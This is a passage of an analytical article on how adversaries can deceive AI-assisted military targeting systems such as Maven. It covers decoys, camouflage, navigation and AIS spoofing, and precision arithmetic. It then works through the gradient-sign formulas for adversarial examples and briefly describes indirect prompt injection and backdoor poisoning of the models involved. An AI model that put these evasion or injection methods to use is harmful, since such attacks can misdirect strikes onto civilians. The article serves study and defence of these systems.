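# Can AI-generated targeting be trusted under attack? Adversarial manipulation and single points of failure

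## From sensor data to a proposed target

AI-assisted targeting software detects, ranks or describes possible targets for the people who decide on strikes. Its output is a proposal, such as a box around a vehicle in a satellite image, a line on a list of priorities, or a paragraph about what an enemy unit appears to be doing. Several armed forces use such software in war. *Beyond Targeting*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists Ukraine's Delta and Israel's Gospel and Lavender alongside the main American platform, Maven Smart System (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026).

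All of these have to work in a contested environment, where an enemy is actively trying to deceive, jam, hack or destroy the systems in use. The enemy's obvious aim is to hide a real target, but it may also want to create a false one, so that the system's users waste a missile or kill civilians and take the blame. It may also cause the system to label a real target correctly but give the wrong coordinates. An enemy with plenty of cheap ways to trigger plausible alerts can flood the reviewers until they cannot examine each one properly. It can also stop the system outright by cutting its power or its links. Planting even a few false alerts can destroy confidence in the system, because officers who believe that some alerts are planted will discount the true ones too.

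### Maven Smart System

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts with drone video that they did not have the staff to watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data-integration company Palantir took over as the main contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, distinguishes Maven, the whole programme, from Maven Smart System, one platform within it. The programme includes recognition models, which are trained to find and label objects in images, video or radar data (the military term is automatic target recognition). Maven Smart System collects the output of those models, and of many other feeds, on one map-based screen. The explainer relies partly on unpublished Palantir documents, so much of its list of functions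 comes from the developer.

The programme was meant to help analysts who had more data than they could examine. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through one day of the company's images. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven in its first years, estimated that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

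### One detection, followed through

Suppose a satellite passes over a truck-mounted missile launcher parked beside a road. The path from the satellite's data to a proposed target in Maven is reasonably well documented. The points where an enemy could interfere are inferred from the system's design, not from recorded attacks on it.

The process begins when a sensor turns reflected light, radar echoes or radio emissions into a file with a time and position attached. According to CSIS, the relevant sources include drone video, ground radar, signals intelligence, documents and synthetic aperture radar, which builds images from radar echoes and can therefore see through cloud. An enemy can affect this step without touching an American computer, because it controls the scene in front of the sensor. It can cover a launcher, put a dummy in the next field, or interfere with the signals the sensor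 uses to determine its position.

The image then goes to a recognition model, which returns a box, a label ("launcher") and usually a confidence score. Maven users see the box in yellow. People tend to trust the score more than they should. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that classifiers can report a wrong label with high confidence, and that armed forces generally lack tools to catch such failures as they happen. An enemy can make the model err by putting a pattern on the launcher's surface. An enemy can also tamper with the training data or the model file, and the number of suppliers matters to that risk. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, found at least 21 private software and AI companies involved in Maven's development, and her interviewees put the number as high as 70. Firms joined and left on a 90-day cycle of building and testing. Palantir has also described how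 detections from other companies' models can go directly into the platform.

Data fusion then combines detections and reports from many sources into one picture. It might merge the launcher's box with an intercepted radio call, an old report of a missile unit in the district and the positions of friendly forces to produce a single marked object on a shared map. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to run through eight or nine systems, with people carrying detections from one to the next. Joining the systems saves a great deal of time, but it also lets an enemy pick the weakest feed. Social media posts, which anyone can write, and commercially bought data are among the inputs that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list for systems of this kind. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, sketch a case in which posts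 by nearby civilians help to produce a ranked list of targets. If two feeds both go back to the same false report, the map may show two sources agreeing when there is only one.

Large language models, the general-purpose text systems behind chatbots, have a less fixed place in the sequence because a user can consult one at almost any point. The model takes in documents, messages and thousands of earlier detections, and produces text such as an answer to a typed question, a description of a pattern over time, or a suggested course of action. For the launcher, it might produce a sentence saying that vehicles of this type have appeared near this road on three of the last five nights. Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day, according to defense officials cited in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). Its language model has been Anthropic's Claude,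 which the Pentagon has moved to replace after a dispute over limits on its use. An enemy can attack this step by putting false facts in a document that it expects the other side to capture or intercept. It can also include instructions that the language model follows when it processes the document, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. A claim in a fluent summary is harder to check than a map coordinate, which a second sensor can verify, because the reader has little means of telling which source the claim came from.

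Nomination uses the launcher's fused entry and supporting intelligence to place it on a prioritised list of proposed targets. For planned air strikes this is the Joint Integrated Prioritized Target List, which takes about 24 hours of a 72-hour planning cycle to produce. (A launcher that may drive off within the hour goes instead to a separate process for unexpected targets, with a small number of aircraft on call.) Maven handles nomination for army artillery, but staffs have mostly built the air list in spreadsheets and slides, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, and the copies stop matching. In their example, which involves no attacker, new information moves a building from the target list to the no-strike list, but one headquarters keeps working from the old copy, which can kill civilians or friendly troops. An attacker able to alter or delay one entry would get the same result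 in the same way. A single shared database would prevent stale copies, but it would also spread a false entry to everyone at once.

In practice, people then review the proposed target at least twice. Analysts confirm or reject the model's label, and the strike request goes up the chain of command. Reviewers approve or refuse based on the image, the label and the supporting reports. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in a video that DefenseScoop reported in March 2026. An enemy can't make the reviewer's decision, but it can shape nearly everything on the reviewer's screen and multiply the number of cases. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the software has framed the decision before the human gets involved. According to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026),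 the reporter Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on the project, describes an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little view of why the machine had flagged each target.

The choice of weapon depends on the target's location and type, the damage the commander wants, the available weapons, aircraft, crews and fuel, and the limits on harm to civilians. The result is a weapon matched to the target and, on approval, an order. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a Maven user compares strike options by time, distance and fuel, and orders the strike from the same screen. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that AI tools can reliably match weapons to targets on their own and would leave that to experienced planners. For artillery, though, once a person approves, Maven passes the target and the fire order directly to the army's system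 for commanding guns and rockets. That link prevents retyping errors, but it also removes a step at which somebody might have noticed that the coordinates fell on a school.

An enemy can also exploit haste at this step. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways's scenario, the target seems about to move, so the analyst asks for options that use only the forces already on station, and the available weapon has a larger blast radius. An enemy who makes a target look ready to leave could likewise push the analyst toward such a weapon.

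The last step is damage assessment. After the strike, imagery and mission reports are used to judge whether the target was destroyed, damaged or missed, and that judgement informs the next target list. The enemy can stage wreckage or hide the fact that a target survived. A decoy that burns convincingly may be recorded as a destroyed launcher, and planners will then underestimate how many launchers remain.

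### The scale of use, and who vouches for it

The journalist Manson reported that Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has grown significantly since. The platform had just over 20,000 reported users in May 2025. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said at a conference that about 50,000 people used it in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

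Most claims about efficiency trace back to one comparison. According to Probasco, the army's 18th Airborne Corps used roughly 20 people to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell, which had drawn on more than 2,000 and which many regard as the most efficient in American military history. The corps did this in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that progresses from simulations to live fire at practice targets. (Her later paper with Mikolic-Torreira dates the result to 2022, CSIS to the exercises of 2023 and 2024.) Probasco's team interviewed soldiers and contractors and watched one of the development exercises, so this is better evidence than a press release, but it is evidence about labour. Practice targets do not try to deceive anyone, and a cell of 20 has far fewer chances to notice a false entry than a staff of 2,000 did. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list the pressure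 to cut people and time further as a risk, since it could leave armed forces less resilient when the software fails. Army leaders hope that firing units will one day make 1,000 decisions an hour, counting both the targets they choose and those they dismiss.

US military fact sheets and statements collected by Defense One (2026) report that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives a total of more than 13,000 by 6 April.

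It is much less clear how much of this Maven accounts for. CSIS writes that it helped with the first day's strikes and calls that day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before. Manson was more careful in an April interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. She said that a thousand targets in a day need not be due to AI, and that Central Command had spoken of AI tools without naming Maven, although her own reporting did name it. IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes* quotes General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, calling the opening strikes the culmination of months and in some cases years of planning against that set of targets. Where planners had studied targets for years, software may have sped up striking them more than finding them. Officials have since made bolder claims, saying, in Terrill's account, that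 they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. Stanley, whose office the Pentagon put in charge of the platform in March, credited it in September with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

Similar caution applies to the claim, which GZERO Media attributes to Manson, that language models raised Maven's capacity from around 1,000 targets a day to 5,000. Her book contains a matching fivefold figure from one unnamed official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplied Maven's image-recognition models. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, complain that journalists often repeat Palantir's marketing without scrutiny. Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon would comment on how Maven had performed in the war, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). In any case, all these figures measure volume,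 and a count of targets struck includes those struck by mistake.

### Kinds of attack

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. The latest edition, from 2025, separates attacks on models that classify or predict from attacks on models that generate text or images.

NIST names three classes of attack for the first group. An evasion attack alters the input to a trained model so that it gives a wrong answer, without changing the model itself. A poisoning attack corrupts the training, most often through the training data, and can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Privacy attacks extract information about the training data or the model. An enemy that learned which vehicle types were missing from a recognition model's training data could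 use those vehicles to try to avoid being recognised.

For generative models, NIST adds supply-chain attacks, which come through components obtained from outside, and two kinds of attack through text. In a direct prompting attack, a hostile user enters the prompts, which on a classified network would require an insider or a stolen account. Indirect prompt injection requires neither, because the attacker puts hostile text in material that a legitimate user asks the model to read.

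NIST also sorts attacks by what they damage. An attack that hides, invents or misplaces a target violates the integrity of the system's output, while one that stops or overloads the system reduces its availability. Attacks that destroy officers' confidence in the system fit these categories less well, because they damage the officers' judgement. A vocabulary for machine learning also doesn't cover everything an enemy might do. A convincing dummy launcher fools people as well as models, and a missile strike on a data centre doesn't exploit a weakness in any model.

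How much the attacker knows makes a large difference. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's structure, its internal parameters and perhaps its training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Grey-box attacks fall in between. A wartime enemy may often have less access than even a black-box attacker, because it cannot send test images to a classified network and read the labels. It sees only what gets bombed, which also depends on other evidence and human choices. Two things could help such an enemy. An adversarial example (an input altered by calculation to make a model err) sometimes works against models other than the one used to make it, which is called transfer. And if a drone crashes in enemy territory, the enemy could in principle recover all the parameters of its onboard recognition model. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list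 poisoned data, misleading inputs and hidden triggers as dangers for military decision support. They say that researchers have observed these failures in experiments, which does not show that anyone has caused them in war.

### Counting the errors

A recognition model can flag a harmless object as a target (a false positive) or miss a real target (a false negative). Recall is the share of real targets that the model flags, and precision is the share of flagged objects that are real targets.

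In a hypothetical district, 100 of the 10,000 vehicles are missile launchers. The model correctly flags 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags 1% of the other vehicles.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other vehicles | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

Of 189 alerts, 90 are real, so precision is 48%. A model that finds nine launchers in ten and errs on one harmless vehicle in a hundred is still wrong in more than half of its alerts, simply because harmless vehicles are so much more common. If *p* is the share of vehicles that are launchers, *r* the recall and *f* the rate of false flags among the rest, then

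precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With only 10 launchers in the district and the same model, precision drops to about 8%.

Plain accuracy, the share of all vehicles the model gets right, is close to useless here. This model scores 98.9%, while a model that never flagged anything would score 99%.

In a contested environment, a trustworthy system is one that keeps performing well when someone is trying to break it. Ordinary tests do not measure this. They give average performance over a fixed set of images, and those averages carry over to the field only as far as the field resembles the set. Conditions can depart from the test set even without an enemy. Soldiers told Probasco's team that they had watched an algorithm get worse as the weather shifted, after which the developers improved it. An enemy, however, will look for the conditions in which a model fails and create them on purpose,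 as often as it can. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention that a classifier trained on sharp images may do badly if combat leaves only low-resolution ones. An opponent can cause this by destroying the better sensors.

Suppose the enemy in the invented district leaves its launchers unchanged but finds a cheap way to make ordinary trucks resemble them, raising the false-flag rate from 1% to 5%. Recall stays at 90%. Alerts rise from 189 to 585, of which the same 90 are real, so precision falls to 15%. If the developer reran the original test, the model would still score 90% recall and a 1% false-flag rate.

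## Decoys, jamming and false position signals

The enemy in the invented district found a cheap way to make trucks resemble missile launchers. Tricks of this sort change the scene, or the signal that reaches the sensor, before any recognition model processes it. The enemy doesn't need to know which model the other side runs, or whether it runs one at all. Armies practised most of these tricks long before AI-assisted targeting existed, but the tricks still appear on current lists of threats. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* names the blinding or spoofing of surveillance sensors as one way to attack military AI, alongside stolen models and poisoned training data. (Spoofing means feeding a receiver a counterfeit signal.)

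An AI targeting system can miss a launcher that blends into the trees (a false negative) or mistake a convincing wooden mock-up for a real one (a false positive). A drone that has its own position wrong can identify a target correctly but give it the wrong coordinates. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues note in the RAND Corporation study *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* that enough false alarms from decoys can force a military to ignore its AI system, though their experiments covered only hiding targets, not decoys.

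### Hiding a real target

Camouflage removes the cues that distinguish an object from its background. Nets and paint do this for an ordinary camera, but a thermal camera may still detect a warm engine under the paint, and radar responds to shape and material regardless of colour. If the sensors pick up too little of a launcher, the model's score stays below the alert threshold and no box appears on the map. A reviewer who looks only at what the model has flagged can't correct the miss.

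NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo shows how effective hiding can be. According to *Disjointed War*, a RAND history of the operation, Yugoslav forces dispersed under trees and in villages, and the weather was good overall on only 21 of the 78 days. Pilots had to identify each target positively, usually from medium altitude. When vehicles did come into the open, information often took so long to get from sensor to aircraft that they could drive away. AI-assisted targeting might have shortened that delay, but it could not have found a tank that no sensor had detected.

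Some concealment in the war in Ukraine seems aimed at software. Photographs from 2023 showed Russian aircraft with tyres laid across their wings. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, later said that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane" (quoted in TWZ's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*). Her remark is good evidence that the trick can work on many models, but not that it has saved an aircraft.

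Around the start of June 2026, Russian military trucks began to appear in zebra stripes, and then in black-and-white swirls. Ukraine was using drones to attack supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front. In RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*, Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin explains that the paint pushes a truck "out of distribution", so it no longer looks like the images the drone's model learned from. People can still easily recognise the truck, and Nezavisen Vesnik's *Нови бизарни руски тактики се шират низ бојното поле*, a Macedonian report, adds that the stripes make it easier for them to spot, so the paint makes sense only deep in the rear, where fewer people are looking. It is unclear whether it works there. A social media post in the same report objects that Ukrainian drones also use thermal imaging, which paint patterns don't affect. Brave1, the Ukrainian defence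 technology programme, told RFE/RL that Ukraine was adapting to the camouflage but declined to give specifics.

Adapting a model to recognize camouflaged vehicles could also increase the danger to civilians, even if the camouflage no longer hides anything. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that a model trained on military buses should not extend its detections to school buses. A developer who loosens a model until it detects striped, swirled and otherwise odd trucks may regain recall but flag more civilian trucks, and Ukraine's drones look for targets on roads that civilians also use.

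The most widely repeated example comes from Paul Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing a detector to warn infantry squads of approaching people. As Business Insider retells it, the team trained the system with Marines for six days. The Marines then put it in the middle of a traffic circle, and eight of them tried to touch it without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, and another walked behind fir branches. The detector missed them. Humphreys's explanation of the stripes would also apply here, since the model had learned what walking people look like and its training presumably included no somersaults.

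The evidence for the story is one person's recollection. HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* notes that the published excerpt attributes it to someone named Phil. Rude Vulture, which is not a particularly authoritative site, identifies Phil Root, deputy director of a DARPA office, as a source. Other retellings, such as Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* and WashU's *The AI battlefield* (2023), rely on the same book and provide no independent confirmation. None of these accounts gives the number of trials or the rate at which the detector caught Marines who simply walked. The Marines had also spent six days in front of the system, so they knew it far better than an enemy would. The anecdote illustrates a weakness that researchers have demonstrated with better evidence, but it doesn't show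 how common that weakness is in fielded systems.

### Objects that look like targets

A decoy has to reproduce whatever the sensor measures. For an ordinary camera, it needs the right shape, size and shadow; for a thermal camera, a heat source in about the right place; and for radar, a strong echo. Few decoys do all of this, so a second kind of sensor can expose many of them.

Zhang and colleagues simulated placing cheap metal reflectors, which show up as bright spots in radar images, on top of military vehicles. A recognition model's mean average precision, which measures how well it locates and identifies vehicles, fell from 57% to 32%. Retraining the model on images with reflectors brought the score back to 56%. Reflectors scattered at random around the scene made no difference to the score, which suggests that the model rarely mistook a bare reflector for a vehicle, since many false detections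 would have lowered it. A radar decoy would probably need to look more like the thing it imitates than a bare reflector does.

An enemy can also transmit false radar echoes instead of reflecting real ones. Zhang and colleagues write that an emitter could place noise or false objects anywhere in a radar image, deceiving both human analysts and the software, though it would need to track the radar very accurately. They leave open how well this would work. If it did, the model would correctly label what the image contained, but the system would propose a strike on an empty field.

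Kosovo is the best-studied case of decoys in a modern air war, and the count is still in dispute. *Disjointed War* sets three tallies of Yugoslav equipment hit side by side:

| | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Department, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| NATO headquarters, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| *Newsweek*, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

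The tallies measure different things. NATO's September figure counts "successful strikes", in which at least two sources confirmed that an aircraft had delivered its weapon on what appeared to be a valid target. *Newsweek*'s comes from a team that searched the ground and found few wrecks. NATO replied that the Yugoslavs had quickly removed damaged vehicles, but the team had seen no drag marks. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* objects that *Newsweek* relied on a working draft, whose raw data NATO later combined with other findings. *Disjointed War* leaves the extent of the damage uncertain and describes it as unlikely that the strikes destroyed many vehicles outright.

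The Independent reported how NATO's assessors sorted 181 claimed strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. They found 26 wrecks, validated another 67 hits from several sources, attributed 19 claims to duplicate reports, and could not confirm 60. They identified the remaining nine targets, 5% of the claims, as decoys. The real share may be higher. Any of the 60 could have been a decoy, and a good decoy could also have passed the test for a successful strike, because cockpit video counted as one of the two sources. The Los Angeles Times had already reported in July 1999 that many supposedly damaged tanks were wood draped with plastic sheeting. By NATO's figures, however, honest double counting inflated the total more than identified decoys did.

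These decoys fooled both pilots and the staffs who later assessed the damage. AI-assisted targeting can lead to the same errors faster, and the model may lack a pilot's ability to recognize when something looks wrong.

Both sides in Ukraine build false targets. The Ukrainian steel company Metinvest said in August 2023 that it had delivered 250 replica guns and radars to the armed forces, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Russische Truppen sollen KI-Drohnen mit Puppen in Uniform täuschen*. The same article cites a 2024 statement by Ukraine's air force chief, an interested party, that Russian missiles had struck decoy Patriot launchers and aircraft. Večernji list's *Neugodno iznenađenje* reports that Rubicon, a Russian drone unit, hit a mock-up F-16 at an airfield in central Ukraine on 26 January 2026. This case is better attested because the unit itself admitted the aircraft was fake. The drone's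 video showed sagging wings and an air intake of the wrong shape. The article does not indicate that a recognition model picked the target.

Russian troops have since tried something similar. In November 2026, photographs showed pickup trucks with uniformed mannequins and mock machine guns beside roads in occupied territory. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* says that these decoys are probably meant for Ukraine's Hornet-2 drones, which can reportedly identify targets on their own, and that there are no reliable data on whether the decoys work.

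The effect of decoys on a system's output is easy to calculate. In the invented district, the model flagged 90 of 100 launchers and 99 harmless vehicles, 189 alerts in all. Suppose the enemy now sets out 100 decoy launchers, and the model flags 80 of them. Alerts rise to 269. The same 90 are real, so precision falls from 48% to 33%, while recall stays at 90%. In general, with *D* decoys of which the model flags a share *g*,

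precision = 90 / (189 + *gD*).

At the same rate of success, about 236 decoys would halve the original precision.

If reviewers can tell a decoy from a launcher, the decoys add 80 reviews to their work. If they can't, the force also wastes weapons on decoys. A force that fires 90 missiles at alerts chosen at random, and always hits what it aims at, would destroy about 43 launchers without the decoys and about 30 with them. The target list would still look more impressive, because the decoys would make it 42% longer.

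### A right label in the wrong place

Jamming hides a signal in noise, while spoofing replaces it with a plausible false one. Both work on radar as well as on satellite navigation. Noise in a radar image can hide a launcher's echo, which produces a false negative. A jammed navigation receiver loses its fix, and an aircraft that falls back on its motion sensors accumulates error as it flies. Either failure gives the crew some sign of trouble, whereas a spoofed receiver keeps giving a false position as if it were working normally.

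That matters for targeting because a drone usually locates an object relative to itself. It combines its own position with the direction and distance to the object. Call the drone's true position *p*, the measured offset to the launcher *d*, and the error in the drone's position *e*. The launcher stands at *p* + *d*, but the software computes

(*p* + *e*) + *d*,

so the whole of *e* passes into the target's coordinates. If the drone is 400 metres from where its receiver places it, the marked launcher is 400 metres off as well. A better recognition model would not help, because its label was correct to begin with. A reviewer who examines the image will see a real launcher and approve the strike, and a weapon that steers by coordinates alone will fly to whatever stands 400 metres away.

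Errors in heading and time can also misplace a target. A one-degree error in the camera's recorded heading shifts the calculated position of an object 10 kilometres away by about 175 metres. Satellite navigation also supplies the time, and a truck moving at 60 kilometres an hour covers about 17 metres every second, so a detection with the wrong timestamp puts it on the wrong stretch of road.

Interference with satellite navigation has become routine around the Persian Gulf. Schuler (2025), in *GPS Jamming in Strait of Hormuz Raises Maritime Safety Concerns*, reported about 970 affected ships a day from 13 June 2025, during the fighting between Israel and Iran. On 17 June two tankers, the *Front Eagle* and the *Adalynn*, collided off the United Arab Emirates. GPS World's *GNSS jamming widespread in Strait of Hormuz, ships collide* notes that the *Front Eagle* had appeared to be on land in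 Iran days earlier, but the Emirates' energy ministry attributed the collision to "navigational misjudgment", according to gCaptain's *Strait of Hormuz Shipping Holds Steady Despite Tanker Collision*. The Joint Maritime Information Center, which issues warnings to merchant ships, advised crews that month to rely more on visual lookout and radar (JMIC, 2025).

Interference grew again when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The maritime company Windward counted over 1,650 affected vessels across the region on 7 March, according to The Indian Express' *Why GPS jamming around the Strait of Hormuz*. Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens* describes screens that showed supertankers circling over land and container ships drifting through a nuclear power plant. On 10 March, ships off the Emirates falsely appeared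 to be sailing in straight lines toward the Strait of Hormuz. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) also reports a European Union warning that navigation systems in the area were "highly likely to be unreliable". In November, jamming was still affecting up to 1,000 ships a day and shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation, according to *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026).

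Iran is usually suspected, but analysts at the tracking company Starboard told The Insider (*At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf*) that the Emirates and Qatar might be responsible for some of the interference, possibly to throw off satellite-guided weapons. If so, a force could lose track of its own position because a friendly state was defending itself.

All these counts concern merchant ships with civilian receivers. Military receivers can use encrypted signals that are much harder to imitate, and military aircraft have other ways to navigate. The reports show that false positions are common in a region where the United States has been selecting targets with AI, but they don't describe a strike that went to the wrong place because of one.

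### Ships that were never there

Large ships use the automatic identification system (AIS) to broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio so that others can avoid them. Public tracking websites and commercial databases also use these broadcasts. Software that builds a picture of a sea area is likely to use such data, so a false broadcast can reach a targeting staff without interfering with the staff's own sensors.

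A ship can broadcast a false position without its crew intending to deceive anyone. The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *The Race to Cross the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) explains that a spoofed ship broadcasts the position its receiver gives it, so other ships see it in the wrong place. Operators sometimes switch AIS off to avoid this, according to Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens*, and their ships then stop appearing on AIS. Data fusion would receive a wrong coordinate in the first case and no coordinate in the second.

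Other tracks are fabricated. Tracks showed nine Swedish Navy ships on manoeuvres on 4 and 5 February 2021, but the Navy confirmed that year that the positions were false. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* describes how analysts found a pattern in the false messages and searched a global database for it. They found matching stretches of track for nearly a hundred American and European naval vessels between August 2020 and July 2021. They compared the suspect tracks of 15 of these vessels with satellite images taken at the same time, and in every case the sea was empty where the track placed the ship. One radar image clearly showed two fishing trawlers but no trace of a much larger American survey vessel, 100 metres long, that was supposed to be nearby. Satellite images did show the same 15 ships when they were sending normal messages.

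Some of the invented voyages were provocative. On 18 and 19 June 2021, a live webcam showed the British destroyer HMS *Defender* docked in Odesa while AIS showed it sailing to the Russian naval base at Sevastopol. Four days later the ship did pass through disputed waters off Crimea, and Russian forces claimed to have fired warning shots. Global Fishing Watch warns that a false track could be used to justify an attack. It doesn't know who made the tracks or how they got into the data. They were recorded as received only by shore antennas, never by satellites, so some may have existed only in the databases and never been broadcast to nearby ships.

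A more recent false ship signal appeared during a blockade. On 22 November 2026 tracking sites began to show the *Khat Shekan* ("Line Breaker"), supposedly a loaded Iranian supertanker, and by the next day it seemed to have sailed past the US Navy. gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) reports that the ship had no registration number and no earlier voyages. FleetLeaks' *Spoofed AIS Tanker Signal Poses as Iranian Ship at Hormuz* (2026) reports that satellite imagery showed no such vessel. Analysts guessed that Tehran was sending a message, but nobody has shown who sent the signal. That week President Trump threatened to put any Iranian ship that tried to break the blockade "at the bottom of the sea". A strike on the broadcast position would have hit empty water or another ship that happened to be there.

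Trackers called the *Khat Shekan* fake within hours. Borrowing a real ship's identity works better. gCaptain notes that before the war, tankers carrying sanctioned Iranian oil sometimes took the names of demolished ships, which made vessels of interest look harmless. Aircraft also broadcast positions they get from satellite navigation, so in principle the same faults can occur in the air.

### Cheap decoys and slow updates

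A decoy is worth building if it costs less than the strike it might draw, multiplied by the chance of drawing it. RFE/RL gives a reported price of $6,000 for a Hornet attack drone. If a roadside mannequin has a one-in-ten chance of attracting one, it is worth making for less than $600, even before counting the real truck the drone might have hit instead. Much more elaborate decoys are justified against an enemy that fires expensive missiles. Cheap drones reduce the money lost on wasted strikes, but not the time analysts spend reviewing alerts. If an analyst needs ten minutes for each alert, the 80 extra alerts in the invented district take more than 13 hours, and a decoy left in place can trigger another alert each time a sensor passes over.

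Retraining can make a particular trick less effective, as the experiment with radar reflectors showed, but how soon depends mostly on people. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a software update takes days to weeks, distributing it takes hours, and training personnel takes weeks. They don't estimate how long it takes to notice the deception, because that depends on luck and on how often somebody checks. Humphreys expects that a model would need thousands of new images to cope with dazzle paint, after which the Russians could change the pattern. Maven's suppliers, for comparison, worked in 90-day cycles.

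Retraining can also help the side that paints the trucks. Nezavisen Vesnik suggests that a retrained model might treat stripes as a sure sign of a Russian military vehicle. The Russians could then leave their trucks plain and paint stripes on scrap.

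## Patterns that make recognition models err

Russian crews can paint stripes on a truck without knowing anything about the model in the drone overhead. An attacker who has a copy of the model, or something close to it, can instead create an adversarial example by calculating which changes to an image will make the model err most. The evidence on such evasion attacks comes from research, much of it done entirely on computers, and none of the studies below describes an attack in a war.

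### The calculation

A recognition model *f* takes an image *x* and returns an answer *f*(*x*). During training, software compares that answer with the correct label *y* and computes a loss *L*, which grows as the answer gets worse. It then adjusts the model's internal parameters to bring the loss down. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and changes the image to push the loss up:

maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *d*), *y*) while the size of *d* stays at or below *e*.

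Here *d* is the list of changes to the pixels and *e* is the limit on their size. Researchers often measure that size by the largest change to any single pixel. If *e* is a few brightness levels out of 255, a person will usually see no difference. Without a limit the problem would be trivial, since the attacker could replace the picture of a launcher with one of an empty field.

To find a good *d*, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The gradient-sign step, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published in 2014, uses only the direction. It brightens a pixel by *e* if that raises the loss and darkens it by *e* if that does:

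*d* = *e* · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*f*(*x*), *y*)).

The gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the image, so one large step can miss better changes. The repeated form takes smaller steps of size *a* and recalculates the gradient each time. After every step it trims any change that has gone over the limit:

*x*ₖ₊₁ = trim[*x*ₖ + *a* · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*f*(*x*ₖ), *y*))].

*ARMOR* (Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses this repeated form to test models that recognise vehicles and ships in radar images, and to produce examples for training those models to resist attack.

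A model that takes only four pixels as input shows why such small changes can matter. It multiplies each pixel's brightness by a fixed weight, adds the results and subtracts 1.3 to get a score. If the score is above zero, the model reports a launcher.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 | |
| Original image | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
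| Altered image | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 |

The original image scores 1.2 − 0.4 + 1.5 − 0.6 − 1.3 = 0.4, so the model correctly reports a launcher. Raising the loss here means lowering the score. With *e* = 0.1, the attacker darkens the two pixels with positive weights and brightens the two with negative weights. Each change lowers the score, for a total drop of 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 3 + 2) = 0.8. The new score is −0.4, so the model no longer reports a launcher.

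Random changes of the same size, *e*, would partly cancel out. If an image has *n* pixels whose weights all have magnitude *w*, the calculated changes shift the score by *ewn*, while random ones typically shift it by about *ew*√*n*. In a million-pixel image, the calculated pattern therefore shifts the score about 1,000 times as much as random noise that looks no different to a person. Real recognition models are nonlinear, but over small changes they often behave linearly enough for the step to work.

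### From pixels to paint

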